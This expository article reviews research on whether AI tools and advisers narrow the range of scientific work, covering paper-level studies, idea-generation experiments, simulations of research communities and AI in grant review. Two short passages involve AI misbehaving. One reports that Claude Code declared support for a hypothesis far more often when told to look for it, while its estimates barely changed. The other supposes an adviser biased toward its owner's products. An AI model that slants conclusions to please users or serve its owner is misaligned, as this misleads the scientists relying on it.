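AI systems that rank ideas by citations or expert opinion could lead scientists to crowd onto the same questions. Two large studies have looked for signs of this kind of narrowing. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compared published papers that use AI with papers that don't. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared AI systems' ideas with people's published papers. The papers that used AI and the AI systems' ideas each covered a narrower range, but the gaps are fairly small, and neither study shows that science as a whole has narrowed.

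### Finding the papers that use AI

Hao and colleagues started from 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of applying it.

The study covered 41 million papers, too many to read, so the researchers trained BERT, a language model, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They used papers from AI journals and conferences as examples of AI research and a random sample of other papers as counterexamples. To check the model, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one, and they agreed almost perfectly. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged nothing else. It wrongly flagged one geology paper because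 it treated the words "representing" and "deep" in the abstract as AI vocabulary.

The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods in them were pattern-finding tools such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at analysing images. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique that many scientists wouldn't call AI, also ranked near the top. The study would therefore count a hospital team that trains a network to find tumours on scans, but not a biologist who got her research question from ChatGPT and didn't mention it in her abstract. In Khosrowi's terms, it mostly covers AI that executes research rather than AI that helps to plan it.

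### How much ground a set of papers covers

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a second language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. The list works like a position on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together. For a set of n papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, the centre is

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

and the "knowledge extent" of the set is the distance from c to whichever paper lies farthest from it.

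They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same field, computed the extent of each set, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The extent can mislead because it depends on one paper, the one farthest from the centre. Suppose the map were a line. Five papers at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have their centre at 2 and an extent of 8. Five papers at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 are more varied, but their centre is at 5 and their extent is only 5. Repeated sampling evens out chance differences between samples but doesn't remove this weakness. Hao and colleagues also computed entropy, which is high when papers spread evenly over the map and low when they bunch together. Entropy was lower for AI papers in every discipline, so the result doesn't rest on the extent alone.

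Shared vocabulary is another possible problem. A paper on asteroids and a paper on heart failure that both train neural networks will share some words, and the map may place them closer together for that reason alone. The mapping model also learned from citations, which should help a little, but AI papers tend to cite the same methods papers. Some of the 4.63% may come from papers that use the same tools to study different questions.

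The paper's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". That figure is the difference between equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers, not a decline over time in the range of topics scientists study. AI papers would shrink that range only if they drew scientists away from other work.

### What the individual scientist gains

Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who use it become project leaders about 1.4 years sooner.

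Much of this gap probably reflects who takes up AI. In the supplement, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts up to then. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting about 24% more citations a year. When they matched on early output instead, the AI users were publishing about 10% more papers. These gains are far smaller than the headline ones, and the matching can't rule out differences in ambition, money or equipment.

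Even so, a 24% gain is a good reason for a scientist to use AI, whatever it does to the range of her field. AI papers also receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers, so a citation-based judge like Scientific Judge would probably learn to prefer proposals that use AI, and therefore topics where AI is easy to use.

### Crowds around popular problems

Hao and colleagues also measured "follow-on engagement", the share of pairs among papers citing the same original in which one paper cites the other. Ten citing papers make 45 pairs, so if nine pairs are linked, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, which in this example would leave about seven linked pairs.

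The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", meaning popular topics where people pay little attention to each other's work. They think this leads to duplication, because the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were much closer on the map than the closest pairs that did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation as with one, and the closest pairs in a larger group tend to be closer by chance.

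Citations to AI papers were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers. The coefficient is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single paper has nearly all of them. Hao and colleagues treat this inequality as a sign of the Matthew effect, but frequent citation of a few widely useful tools would produce the same pattern without any unfairness.

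However, a single AI paper seems to inspire slightly broader work. The researchers call a paper and the papers that cite it a family, and the families of AI papers covered 3.46% more ground than those of other papers. This is compatible with the narrowing if scientists who use AI gather around the same popular problems and other people then apply each method in different directions. If so, the narrowing happens when scientists choose a problem for AI to work on, which is also when they set the research agenda.

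### Data, not funders

In the supplement, the researchers sort papers into 1,883 topics to see where scientists used AI most. AI use had almost no correlation (below 0.1) with a topic's earlier citation record or with funders' tendency to favour AI projects in that topic, which the researchers estimated from about 31 million funding acknowledgments.

The abundance of data did correlate with AI use, at 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 since then. The researchers measured abundance by how often titles and abstracts mention words such as "data" and "dataset". AI papers use these words a lot, so the measure may be partly circular.

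If the finding holds, AI papers gathered in certain areas because scientists went where the data were, without anyone planning it. Some agenda-setting power then belongs to the people who pay for datasets, often years earlier and for other reasons. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures only because biologists had spent decades determining structures and collecting them. Since funders pay for many datasets, the weak link with funders' preferences doesn't show that they lack influence. In its summary of the study, the University of Chicago says policy should reward gathering new data and doing research in areas with little data.

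Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation, since data-rich topics may have been crowded before researchers used AI in them. To test for this, they split topics into ten tiers by data abundance, and did the same for funding and earlier impact. Within every tier, AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers. This makes it harder to attribute the narrowing to the topics themselves, but it also means that data abundance can't be the whole explanation.

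The study provides little evidence on whether a narrower range of research does any harm. Across 252 subfields, the range of research had almost no correlation with how often papers were cited or how disruptive they were. Hao and colleagues conclude that variety does not harm a subfield, but the same figures show no benefit either, so the case against narrowing has to rest on other evidence, such as simulations of whole research communities.

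### Testing machines that propose ideas

Tang and Yang studied AI that proposes research. They grouped recent papers in 12 fields into 155 research areas and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers. An AI agent received the titles and abstracts of one set and had to propose new research. Most of the agents could also search for more papers, but only those published by then.

Tang and Yang ran five agent designs with five language models and obtained 219,655 usable ideas. The simplest design just asks a model for an idea. AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its own proposal. ResearchAgent works through the problem, the method and the experiment in turn. Agent Laboratory has the model play a postdoc and a PhD student who discuss a plan. The fifth is Tang and Yang's reconstruction of Google's Co-Scientist, including its tournament.

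Another model then extracted the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, to reduce the effect of writing style. Tang and Yang measured the distance between texts on a map of meaning similar to the one Hao and colleagues used, where 0 means two texts are in the same place.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
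| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's frontier topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The frontier topics are the most common 10% of keywords in a field's papers from the following year. The human papers were the starting papers for the breadth measure, and later papers that cited at least one of the five for the other two measures.

AI ideas were less varied than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were very slightly more varied, but the difference could be due to chance. Mathematics followed the general pattern on the other two measures, and its shortfall on frontier topics was one of the larger ones.

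Ideas from different agent designs were 0.572 apart on average, so mixing designs closed only about 40% of the gap with human papers. Mixing language models had much the same effect. Competition between AI companies might therefore keep research more varied than a single dominant system would, but less varied than human scientists do.

Tang and Yang also report that only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. This may be their most relevant result for the research agenda, but there is no matching figure for human papers, most of which may also apply new methods to old questions. Language models labelled the ideas, and when three models labelled the same ideas, all three agreed on whether the question was new in 74% of cases.

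### How fair the comparison was

Nearly all the ideas came from fairly small open models. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, accounted for about 1% of the runs, all of which started from 2022 papers. It scored 0.518 on breadth, against 0.585 for the matching human papers, and stayed closer to its starting papers than the average model did. The stronger model was therefore no broader in this small sample. Unlike the other models' ideas, its ideas sat among papers that were about as well cited as later human work. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

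The distance test would give people higher scores than the agents even if people explored no more boldly. Each agent received all five papers and an instruction to build on them, while a human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited just one. A chemist might cite one of the five for a measuring technique in a paper about something else, and her paper would then look like a bold departure.

The agents' instructions also mattered. Ideas from the simplest design were at a distance of 0.265 from the starting papers. Ideas from Agent Laboratory, which is prompted for something "unlike anything seen before", were at 0.382, close to the human figure of 0.410. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were also more alike than those of any other design. Its prompt seems to have moved them farther from the starting papers, though in similar directions.

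The comparison is also between unfiltered AI ideas and published papers, which contain only the scientists' ideas that passed selection. This selection could bias the result in either direction. Journals favour novelty, which could make published work look more varied than the ideas behind it. But reviewers in the Boudreau experiment marked down highly novel proposals, which suggests that scientists' unfiltered ideas may be more varied than their papers, and the true gap between scientists and AI larger.

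The frontier test counts a direction as good if scientists chose that topic the following year, so a system that found valuable ideas nobody was pursuing would fail it. But such a system should at least end up far from its starting papers. These agents stayed close to theirs and also missed the frontier, so they probably weren't finding valuable neglected topics.

### Other experiments on the variety of ideas

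Newer models show the same tendency, and one experiment suggests a cause. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature from before 2026, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. They broke each proposal into parts, such as its problem, approach and research plan, and measured how much of it had no match among the most similar proposals.

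Research on machine learning systems is a typical case. Human papers scored 85% on this measure. A model called K2 Horizon scored 49% when it chose its own topics and 83% when the researchers assigned them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 rose from 32% to 74% with assigned topics. Much of the narrowness seems to arise because a model that answers the same open request hundreds of times keeps producing the same topics. Showing the agents which topics were already crowded made little difference. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 15% with this information and 17% without it.

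Assigning topics did not bring the proposals much closer to what people went on to do. On average across all the experiments, the proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only about 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The models often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approach.

These mismatches could be overlooked opportunities, so Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate a sample of proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that resembled one and about 70 for human papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were mostly weaker ideas. But the ideas in published papers had already worked well enough to publish, while the proposals were untested. Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the AI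 proposals as coming from AI, which may have affected their ratings.

Carrying out ideas tests them better than reviewing written proposals does. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model, and blind reviewers rated the finished projects. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the experts' ideas between proposal and finished project, which erased the AI ideas' initial lead. Ranking ideas by their written proposals could therefore overrate AI ideas and take laboratory time from better ones.

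Outside science, studies usually find that AI improves the average idea but makes ideas more alike. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top 10%, but resembled each other more. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in toy design, where only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with all of the human ones. The same review cites a study of 52,000 chess players, who improved with AI feedback but converged on similar openings. *Epitome* (2025) repeated a well-known creative-writing experiment in Chinese and found that AI-assisted texts were 9% to 11% more alike than texts people wrote without AI.

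People can develop ideas with an AI instead of taking its first answer. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares research proposals that people developed with an AI to ones they developed with another person. Reviewers rated the two kinds about equally. The two proposals addressed the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so switching partners may change the question without changing the quality. But two pairs of people might choose different questions just as often.

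AI doesn't always reduce variety. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used a dataset that 73 teams of human researchers had already used to test the same question. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams'. Claude Code's were more varied, partly because it ran about three times as many statistical analyses as Codex. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones.

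This is good evidence against the fear that AI will make everyone analyse data in the same way, though Codex did use ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs. Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the question, so we can't learn from this study how agents choose questions. The agents' conclusions were easier to steer than their estimates. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared support in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, while its estimates barely changed.

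### Published research since ChatGPT

If AI had noticeably narrowed science, published papers should have become more alike. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year and discipline, they measured how little the words and scientific terms overlapped in random pairs of papers, so a lower average means more similar papers.

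In physics and mathematics the average stayed flat. In computer science it fell steadily, but the decline began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to people crowding into deep learning and generative AI, as researchers often do with popular topics.

Boilerplate caused much of the apparent decline in diversity in the health and life sciences, which had seemed to confirm critics' fears and steepened after 2022. Biomedical papers increasingly carry the same standard passages on licensing, data sharing and who did what, which makes papers on unrelated subjects look alike. Most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 such phrases.

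This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues. AI papers made up less than 1% of their collection, so a small difference between those papers and others would hardly affect an average over all of science. The test by Bekkerman and colleagues could also miss a modest change. Two random papers share so little vocabulary that the average is always near its maximum, and a few thousand scientists moving to a popular topic would barely shift it. The data cover only three years after ChatGPT's release, and many papers from those years report projects that began before it. So far, most tests have found that AI's suggestions are narrower than scientists' published work, but the evidence doesn't show that those suggestions have narrowed what scientists publish.

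### Who decides how wide the search is

None of these studies recorded who chose the research questions, so their evidence on control is indirect. They do show that the range of AI ideas depends heavily on choices people make in using the model. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the proposals became more varied because the researchers supplied a list of topics. They assigned each topic in proportion to how often earlier papers had covered it, with extra weight on recent years. The agents explored widely within a range set by the existing literature, and a different list would have produced a different range.

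The same issue arises in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for keeping ideas apart. Xu, Wang and colleagues first asked a Claude model for one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, using only their biographies and publication titles. Four of the 24 got an idea nearly the same as a colleague's. Both pairs of ideas were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, a popular and well-cited theme.

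The team then built a system that writes several candidate directions for each researcher and picks one by the rule

score = fit − λ × similarity,

where fit is how well the direction suits the researcher, similarity is its closeness to the most similar direction already chosen for someone else, and λ sets how much repetition counts against it. Suppose λ is 0.5. A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.35. Another with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.63 and wins, at almost no cost to the researcher.

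In a test with 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, while the directions kept 99.9% of their fit. A language model scored the fit, so the researchers might not agree. Still, this suggests that research communities can avoid much of the repetition with little loss of fit, because most people have several suitable projects.

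But the rule works only if a single system collects everyone's candidate directions and assigns them. Whoever runs that system sets λ, defines what counts as a good fit, and learns what every participating laboratory might do next. Scientists who consult a chatbot separately may get repetitive advice, but no one is allocating projects among them. Using the rule to widen the range of research would give the system's operator more power over the agenda than the chatbot's maker has now.

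## A simulated research community with one shared AI adviser

A narrower range of research does harm only if scientists discover less as a result. Nobody can run the same field twice, once with an AI adviser and once without, so philosophers of science build simple models of research communities. These models can show when variety leads to more discoveries and what happens to that variety when everyone takes advice from the same source, but they can't measure how much a real field has lost.

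### Why a field should split its efforts

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly uses them, and the problem remains unsolved.

To put numbers on this, suppose that ten laboratories can choose between two approaches. If n laboratories work on the first approach, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ). If n work on the second, it succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first is twice as promising at any level of effort, and on both, each extra laboratory adds half as much as the one before. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

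1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the two approaches' chances of success.

| Laboratories on the first approach | Laboratories on the second | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 65.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 68.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.3% |

The tenth laboratory on the first approach adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chance of success. Moving it to the second approach would add about 6 points, because it has a 15% chance of success there, which helps in the 40% of cases where the first approach fails.

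Kitcher's own version assumes that the two approaches can't both succeed, which makes the algebra easier. With N scientists, the best number to put on the first approach is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra workers. In the example k is ln 2, or about 0.69, and n comes out at 5.5, so an almost even split is best. The first approach would have to be hundreds of times more promising before all ten laboratories should use it. That depends on a generous assumption, that a single laboratory can get halfway to everything an approach has to offer.

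Kitcher argues that ambition can lead some laboratories to work on the less promising approach. Suppose each successful approach earns a prize, and every laboratory working on it has an equal chance of winning. With all ten on the first approach, each has about a 6% chance of a prize, while a laboratory that moves to the second alone has 15%. Laboratories keep moving until seven are on the first approach and three on the second, when none would gain by switching. Selfish laboratories therefore end up very close to the best split, whereas if they all follow the best evidence, the community's chance of success stays at 60%.

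This can fail if an approach needs a critical mass of people. A researcher who switches alone then achieves nothing, so nobody wants to go first. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director with enough power to move a whole group at once.

This account also assumes that laboratories know the odds and what their rivals are doing. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two of the key assumptions changes the model's behavior, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. In their own model, scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) criticize this model in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, arguing that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy and that Weisberg and Muldoon haven't shown that dividing the work helps scientists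 learn more. So the case for variety holds only under some conditions.

An AI adviser that ranks the two approaches by their chance of success and gives everyone the same answer would put all ten laboratories on the first. Its ranking would be correct, but following it would lower the field's chance of success by about ten percentage points. An adviser that counted how many laboratories were already on each approach could recommend the best split instead, so the loss comes from the ranking objective.

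### When scientists hear too much from each other

Variety can also help scientists who are all trying to settle the same question. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists choosing between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows the old treatment works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the scientists can't tell whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist gives 1,000 patients the treatment she currently thinks is better, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

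If everyone returns to the old treatment, nobody collects data on the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent. This can easily happen, since the new treatment has about a 46% chance of looking worse than the old in a batch of 1,000 patients. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can turn the whole community against the new treatment at once. If the scientists form a ring in which each hears only from two neighbors, a few of them usually keep trying the new treatment long enough for its advantage to show. The rings took longer to agree than the communities that shared every result, but they settled on the better treatment more often.

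Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulation with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of the ring mostly disappears. The benefit is gone once the new treatment works at least 52.5% of the time, when only about one batch in twenty is misleading. It also shrinks in large communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring got the right answer 100% of the time and the fully connected community 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected community.

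Hiding results from scientists is therefore an inefficient way to preserve variety, and it helps only when the question is hard. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer having scientists who stubbornly keep testing the less popular option, or requiring more evidence to settle a question. Both let everybody see all the data. In all the models they examined, a community needed a period of disagreement, which philosophers call transient diversity, before it settled on an answer. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many known ways of improving teamwork succeed because they prolong this period.

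A shared AI adviser is like the fully connected community in Zollman's model because news of a promising result reaches everyone quickly. But scientists in the model receive the data and judge it themselves, while people who ask an adviser may receive only its conclusion.

### A hundred teams and a million strategies

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, added an AI adviser to a simulated community of 100 research teams. They represent a team's research strategy as a string of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain machine-learning model or a certain animal test. That allows for just over a million strategies. Each has a score, called its fitness, and the best possible strategy scores 1. The score is the average of the decisions' contributions:

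f = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N) / N,

where N is the number of decisions, here 20, and each contribution φ depends on one decision and on K others. This setup is called an NK landscape, and biologists used it to study evolution before social scientists adopted it. If K is 0, a team can improve its decisions one at a time until it reaches the best strategy. When K is higher, the decisions interfere with one another and a team can get stuck.

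An invented case with only two decisions shows how. A team developing a drug has to choose its form and where patients will take it:

| | At a clinic | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Long-acting injection | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Daily pill | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A team with a daily pill for use at home scores 0.6. Patients can't easily inject themselves, so switching to an injection at home lowers the score to 0.4. They won't visit a clinic every day, so giving the pill at a clinic lowers it to 0.3. The team has to change both at once to reach 0.9, and if it tries one change at a time it will stay at 0.6.

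In the full model, the AI can help with ten of the 20 decisions, such as how to analyse data or predict chemical properties. It can't help with the other ten, such as how to work with patients. An important setting is how separate the two halves are. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this by the share of each decision's links, including its effect on itself, that stay within its own half. In most of their reported results K is 9, so a share of 0.6 means that a decision depends on five others in its own half and four in the other half. A share of 1 means that the halves are separate problems.

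Each team starts with a random strategy and has the expertise to change 5, 10 or 15 of the decisions by itself. In each round it does one of three things:

- It copies. Usually in 10% of rounds, it looks at the teams it is in touch with and takes over the whole strategy of the most successful one, if that raises its own score.
- It asks the AI, and accepts the advice if that raises its score.
- It explores, by changing one of the decisions it has expertise in and keeping the change if the score rises.

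Copying takes priority, and the AI use rate, which ranged from 12.5% to 87.5%, sets how a team divides its remaining rounds between asking the AI and exploring. A failed attempt still uses up a round. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the average score with that of the same community without AI. Nearly every community had converged on a single strategy by the end of 100 rounds. They measured diversity by counting the decisions on which two teams differ, averaging over all pairs, and summing over the rounds.

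### The same advice for everyone

With uniform advice, the AI finds the team with the highest score and recommends that team's choices for the ten decisions the AI can help with. In the drug example, the best team uses injections at a clinic, so the AI tells the pill-at-home team to switch to injections. Switching would lower that team's score from 0.6 to 0.4, so the team refuses and wastes a round. If it had copied the best team's whole strategy, it would have reached 0.9.

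Uniform advice reliably raised the final score only when at least 80% of the links stayed within their own half, and mainly when teams used the AI at a low or moderate rate. At 70% or below, it at best made no difference, and it lowered the score when teams relied on it heavily. Even on problems that split cleanly, the benefit shrank as use increased.

The AI adviser also reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. Communities lost the most diversity on problems that split into separate parts, but they still did better than communities without AI because the teams were converging on good choices. On problems whose parts depended on each other, they lost less diversity but gained nothing from the adviser, because they spent rounds asking for advice that didn't fit instead of exploring.

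Early in the project, uniform advice helped whether teams had expertise in 5 decisions or in 15. An earlier version of the paper by Fazelpour and colleagues reports an early gain of more than 20% when the problem splits completely. By the end, the teams with narrow expertise still had a small benefit, but the communities with broad expertise had often fallen behind those without AI because they had agreed too soon on a strategy that was merely good. A funder who evaluated the system after the first tenth of the project would have judged it favorably in both cases.

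### Varying the advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. One is randomised advice, where the AI picks one of the ten best teams at random and recommends its choices. This addresses premature agreement, and when the problem split completely, the community kept its gains even if teams asked the AI often. On tangled problems, randomised advice was no better than uniform advice, because the AI was still recommending choices made for another team's circumstances. The pill-at-home team gains nothing if the AI recommends injections based on the second-best team's choices instead of the best team's. Some funders now choose among good grant proposals at random to avoid a similar uniformity.

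The other remedy is personalised advice. The AI looks at the asking team's whole strategy and recommends the one change, among the ten decisions it can help with, that would raise that team's score most. This produced substantial gains on tangled problems, where uniform advice had failed. At low rates of use, it also kept diversity at or slightly above the level of a community without AI, since teams in different positions received different advice.

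A further test supports the idea that fit with the team is what matters. Fazelpour and colleagues built an adviser that, like the uniform one, passes on all ten of an existing team's choices, but it picks the team whose choices would suit the asker best. This adviser did substantially better than the uniform one.

Personalised advice lost some of its advantage when the problem split completely, and randomised advice then did slightly better. This is likely partly because the adviser looks only one step ahead, so it leads teams to the nearest decent solution. A version that could recommend two changes at once did better. Teams also likely spent too little effort on the half of the problem that the AI couldn't advise on. The gains were much larger when most of their expertise lay in that half. A laboratory that buys such a system would therefore be sensible to hire for the work the system can't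 do.

An earlier model by some of the same researchers was less encouraging. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues let the AI handle only 4 of the 20 decisions. It tried all 16 combinations and recommended the best one for the team that asked. Personalised advice helped when teams asked in a quarter of the rounds in which they could, but when they asked in three quarters, the community ended up worse off than one with no AI. The advice helped early on, but teams kept asking in later rounds, when the AI had almost nothing left to offer. On a more complex problem, frequent asking remained useful.

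In that model, the community held up best under heavy use when only half the teams had the AI. Teams with it made fast early progress, teams without it kept exploring, and each group could copy from the other. That is a reason not to give every laboratory the same system, but O'Brien and colleagues assigned access at random. In practice, rich institutions would probably get it, and the researchers don't know whether the benefit would remain in that case.

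In both models, teams can consult an adviser too often. In the 2026 simulations, performance rose with use and then fell for every kind of adviser. Fazelpour and colleagues suspect a problem like overfishing, in which each team gains by asking now but the community needs somebody to explore. They suggest that institutions could limit how often scientists consult AI advisers, or encourage the use of several different ones. They didn't simulate teams that choose their own rate of use, so the overfishing problem remains a conjecture.

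### The illusion of exploratory breadth

The simulation draws on a warning in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. They compare science that relies on AI to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but can lose everything to one disease. In an epistemic monoculture, members of a research community have come to use the same methods or ask the same questions.

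They expect AI to encourage this because scientists will prefer the questions that AI can help with. This has happened with other tools. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on questionnaires, which are easy to put online, and less on observing what people do. With AI, questions that depend on context or can't be turned into numbers would probably get less attention.

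The narrowing is hard to notice because of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Suppose a field has 1,000 testable hypotheses and AI tools can test 300 of them. Once scientists have tested 270, they may think they have explored 90% of the field, though they have explored only 27%. Measurements of narrowing, such as Hao and colleagues' comparison of papers with and without AI, are useful partly because scientists may not notice it themselves.

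Messeri and Crockett also point out that building an AI tool involves dozens or even hundreds of judgments, such as which data to include, that most of its users never see. Uniform advice in the simulation similarly passes on the best team's choices without the circumstances that made them successful. The results support this part of the warning, at least for problems that can't be cleanly divided into parts.

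But the simulation can't test the illusion itself. The teams always know their exact score, so no team can be wrong about how well it is doing. They also all work on the same problem, so no question can be overlooked. The closest the simulation comes to such a test is in runs where teams concentrated their expertise on decisions the AI already handled. Personalised advice helped these teams less than it helped teams whose expertise lay elsewhere, which is roughly what one would expect if people crowd into work that suits the AI.

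Messeri and Crockett doubt that better technology can solve the problem. The success of personalised advice is some evidence against their view, because a change in design made a large difference. But a personalised adviser needs to know everything about how a team works, much of which scientists never write down. Recording it would be a lot of work for institutions.

### Budgets, careers and the adviser's owner

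Every simulated team can act in every round, however badly it is doing. Real teams run out of money, often before an unusual strategy has had time to work, so a real community might lose its variety sooner. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that how scientists spread across approaches depends partly on institutions inside and outside science, not only on individual choices. The model has no such institutions. A funder that adopted the AI's ranking could make its advice close to an order, even if every team remained free to ignore it.

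The teams have no careers either. A team's reward depends only on its own strategy, not on whether it is first or its topic is popular. The simulation therefore omits both the pressure to join a popular topic and the prize that drew Kitcher's laboratories to the neglected approach. It is hard to say which omission matters more.

The simulated adviser is also honest and has access to every team's true score, and the personalised version can predict exactly what each change would do. Fazelpour and colleagues tested a personalised adviser that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. Random mistakes do little harm in this model because teams recognise bad advice at once and refuse it.

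An adviser's mistakes could all favor its owner's interests. Suppose the owner sells software for designing pills, and the adviser recommends pills a little too often. In the drug example, the team with injections at a clinic would see its score drop from 0.9 to 0.3 and reject the advice. But a real team might discover the mistake only after years of trials, while other teams followed the same recommendation.

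Open communication among scientists might protect them against this. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased participants try to win the community over to their views, and better-connected communities do better. So the already weak case for keeping scientists apart is even weaker when somebody is trying to steer them. But it matters that they hear from one another directly, because if they learn of each other's results only through the adviser, they depend on its owner for the evidence they would need to catch a bias.

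The simulation's most important limitation for studying agenda-setting is that all the teams share one measure of success, which nobody had to choose. It is therefore of little use for understanding fields whose members disagree over what is worth finding out. In the model, a community also needs variety only until it reaches agreement. Whether a field should permanently keep several lines of research going depends on what its members value, which the simulation does not represent.

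## Funders that let AI sort grant proposals

Two funders have used AI to help decide which research to fund. A Spanish foundation trained models on its past reviewers' scores to screen out weak health proposals. In the United States, officials asked ChatGPT a one-sentence question about humanities grants they were looking to cancel.

### Too many proposals, and reviewers who disagree

Funders have good reason to want help sorting proposals. The Research on Research Institute, which studies how funders work, found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Bids for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, applications have grown by more than 80% in seven years while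 the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data*. Every proposal needs several expert readers, most of whom are also busy writing proposals.

Scores have also become less useful for telling proposals apart. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of Marie Curie fellowship proposals now fall below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%. They link this drop to the spread of AI writing tools, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the tools caused it.

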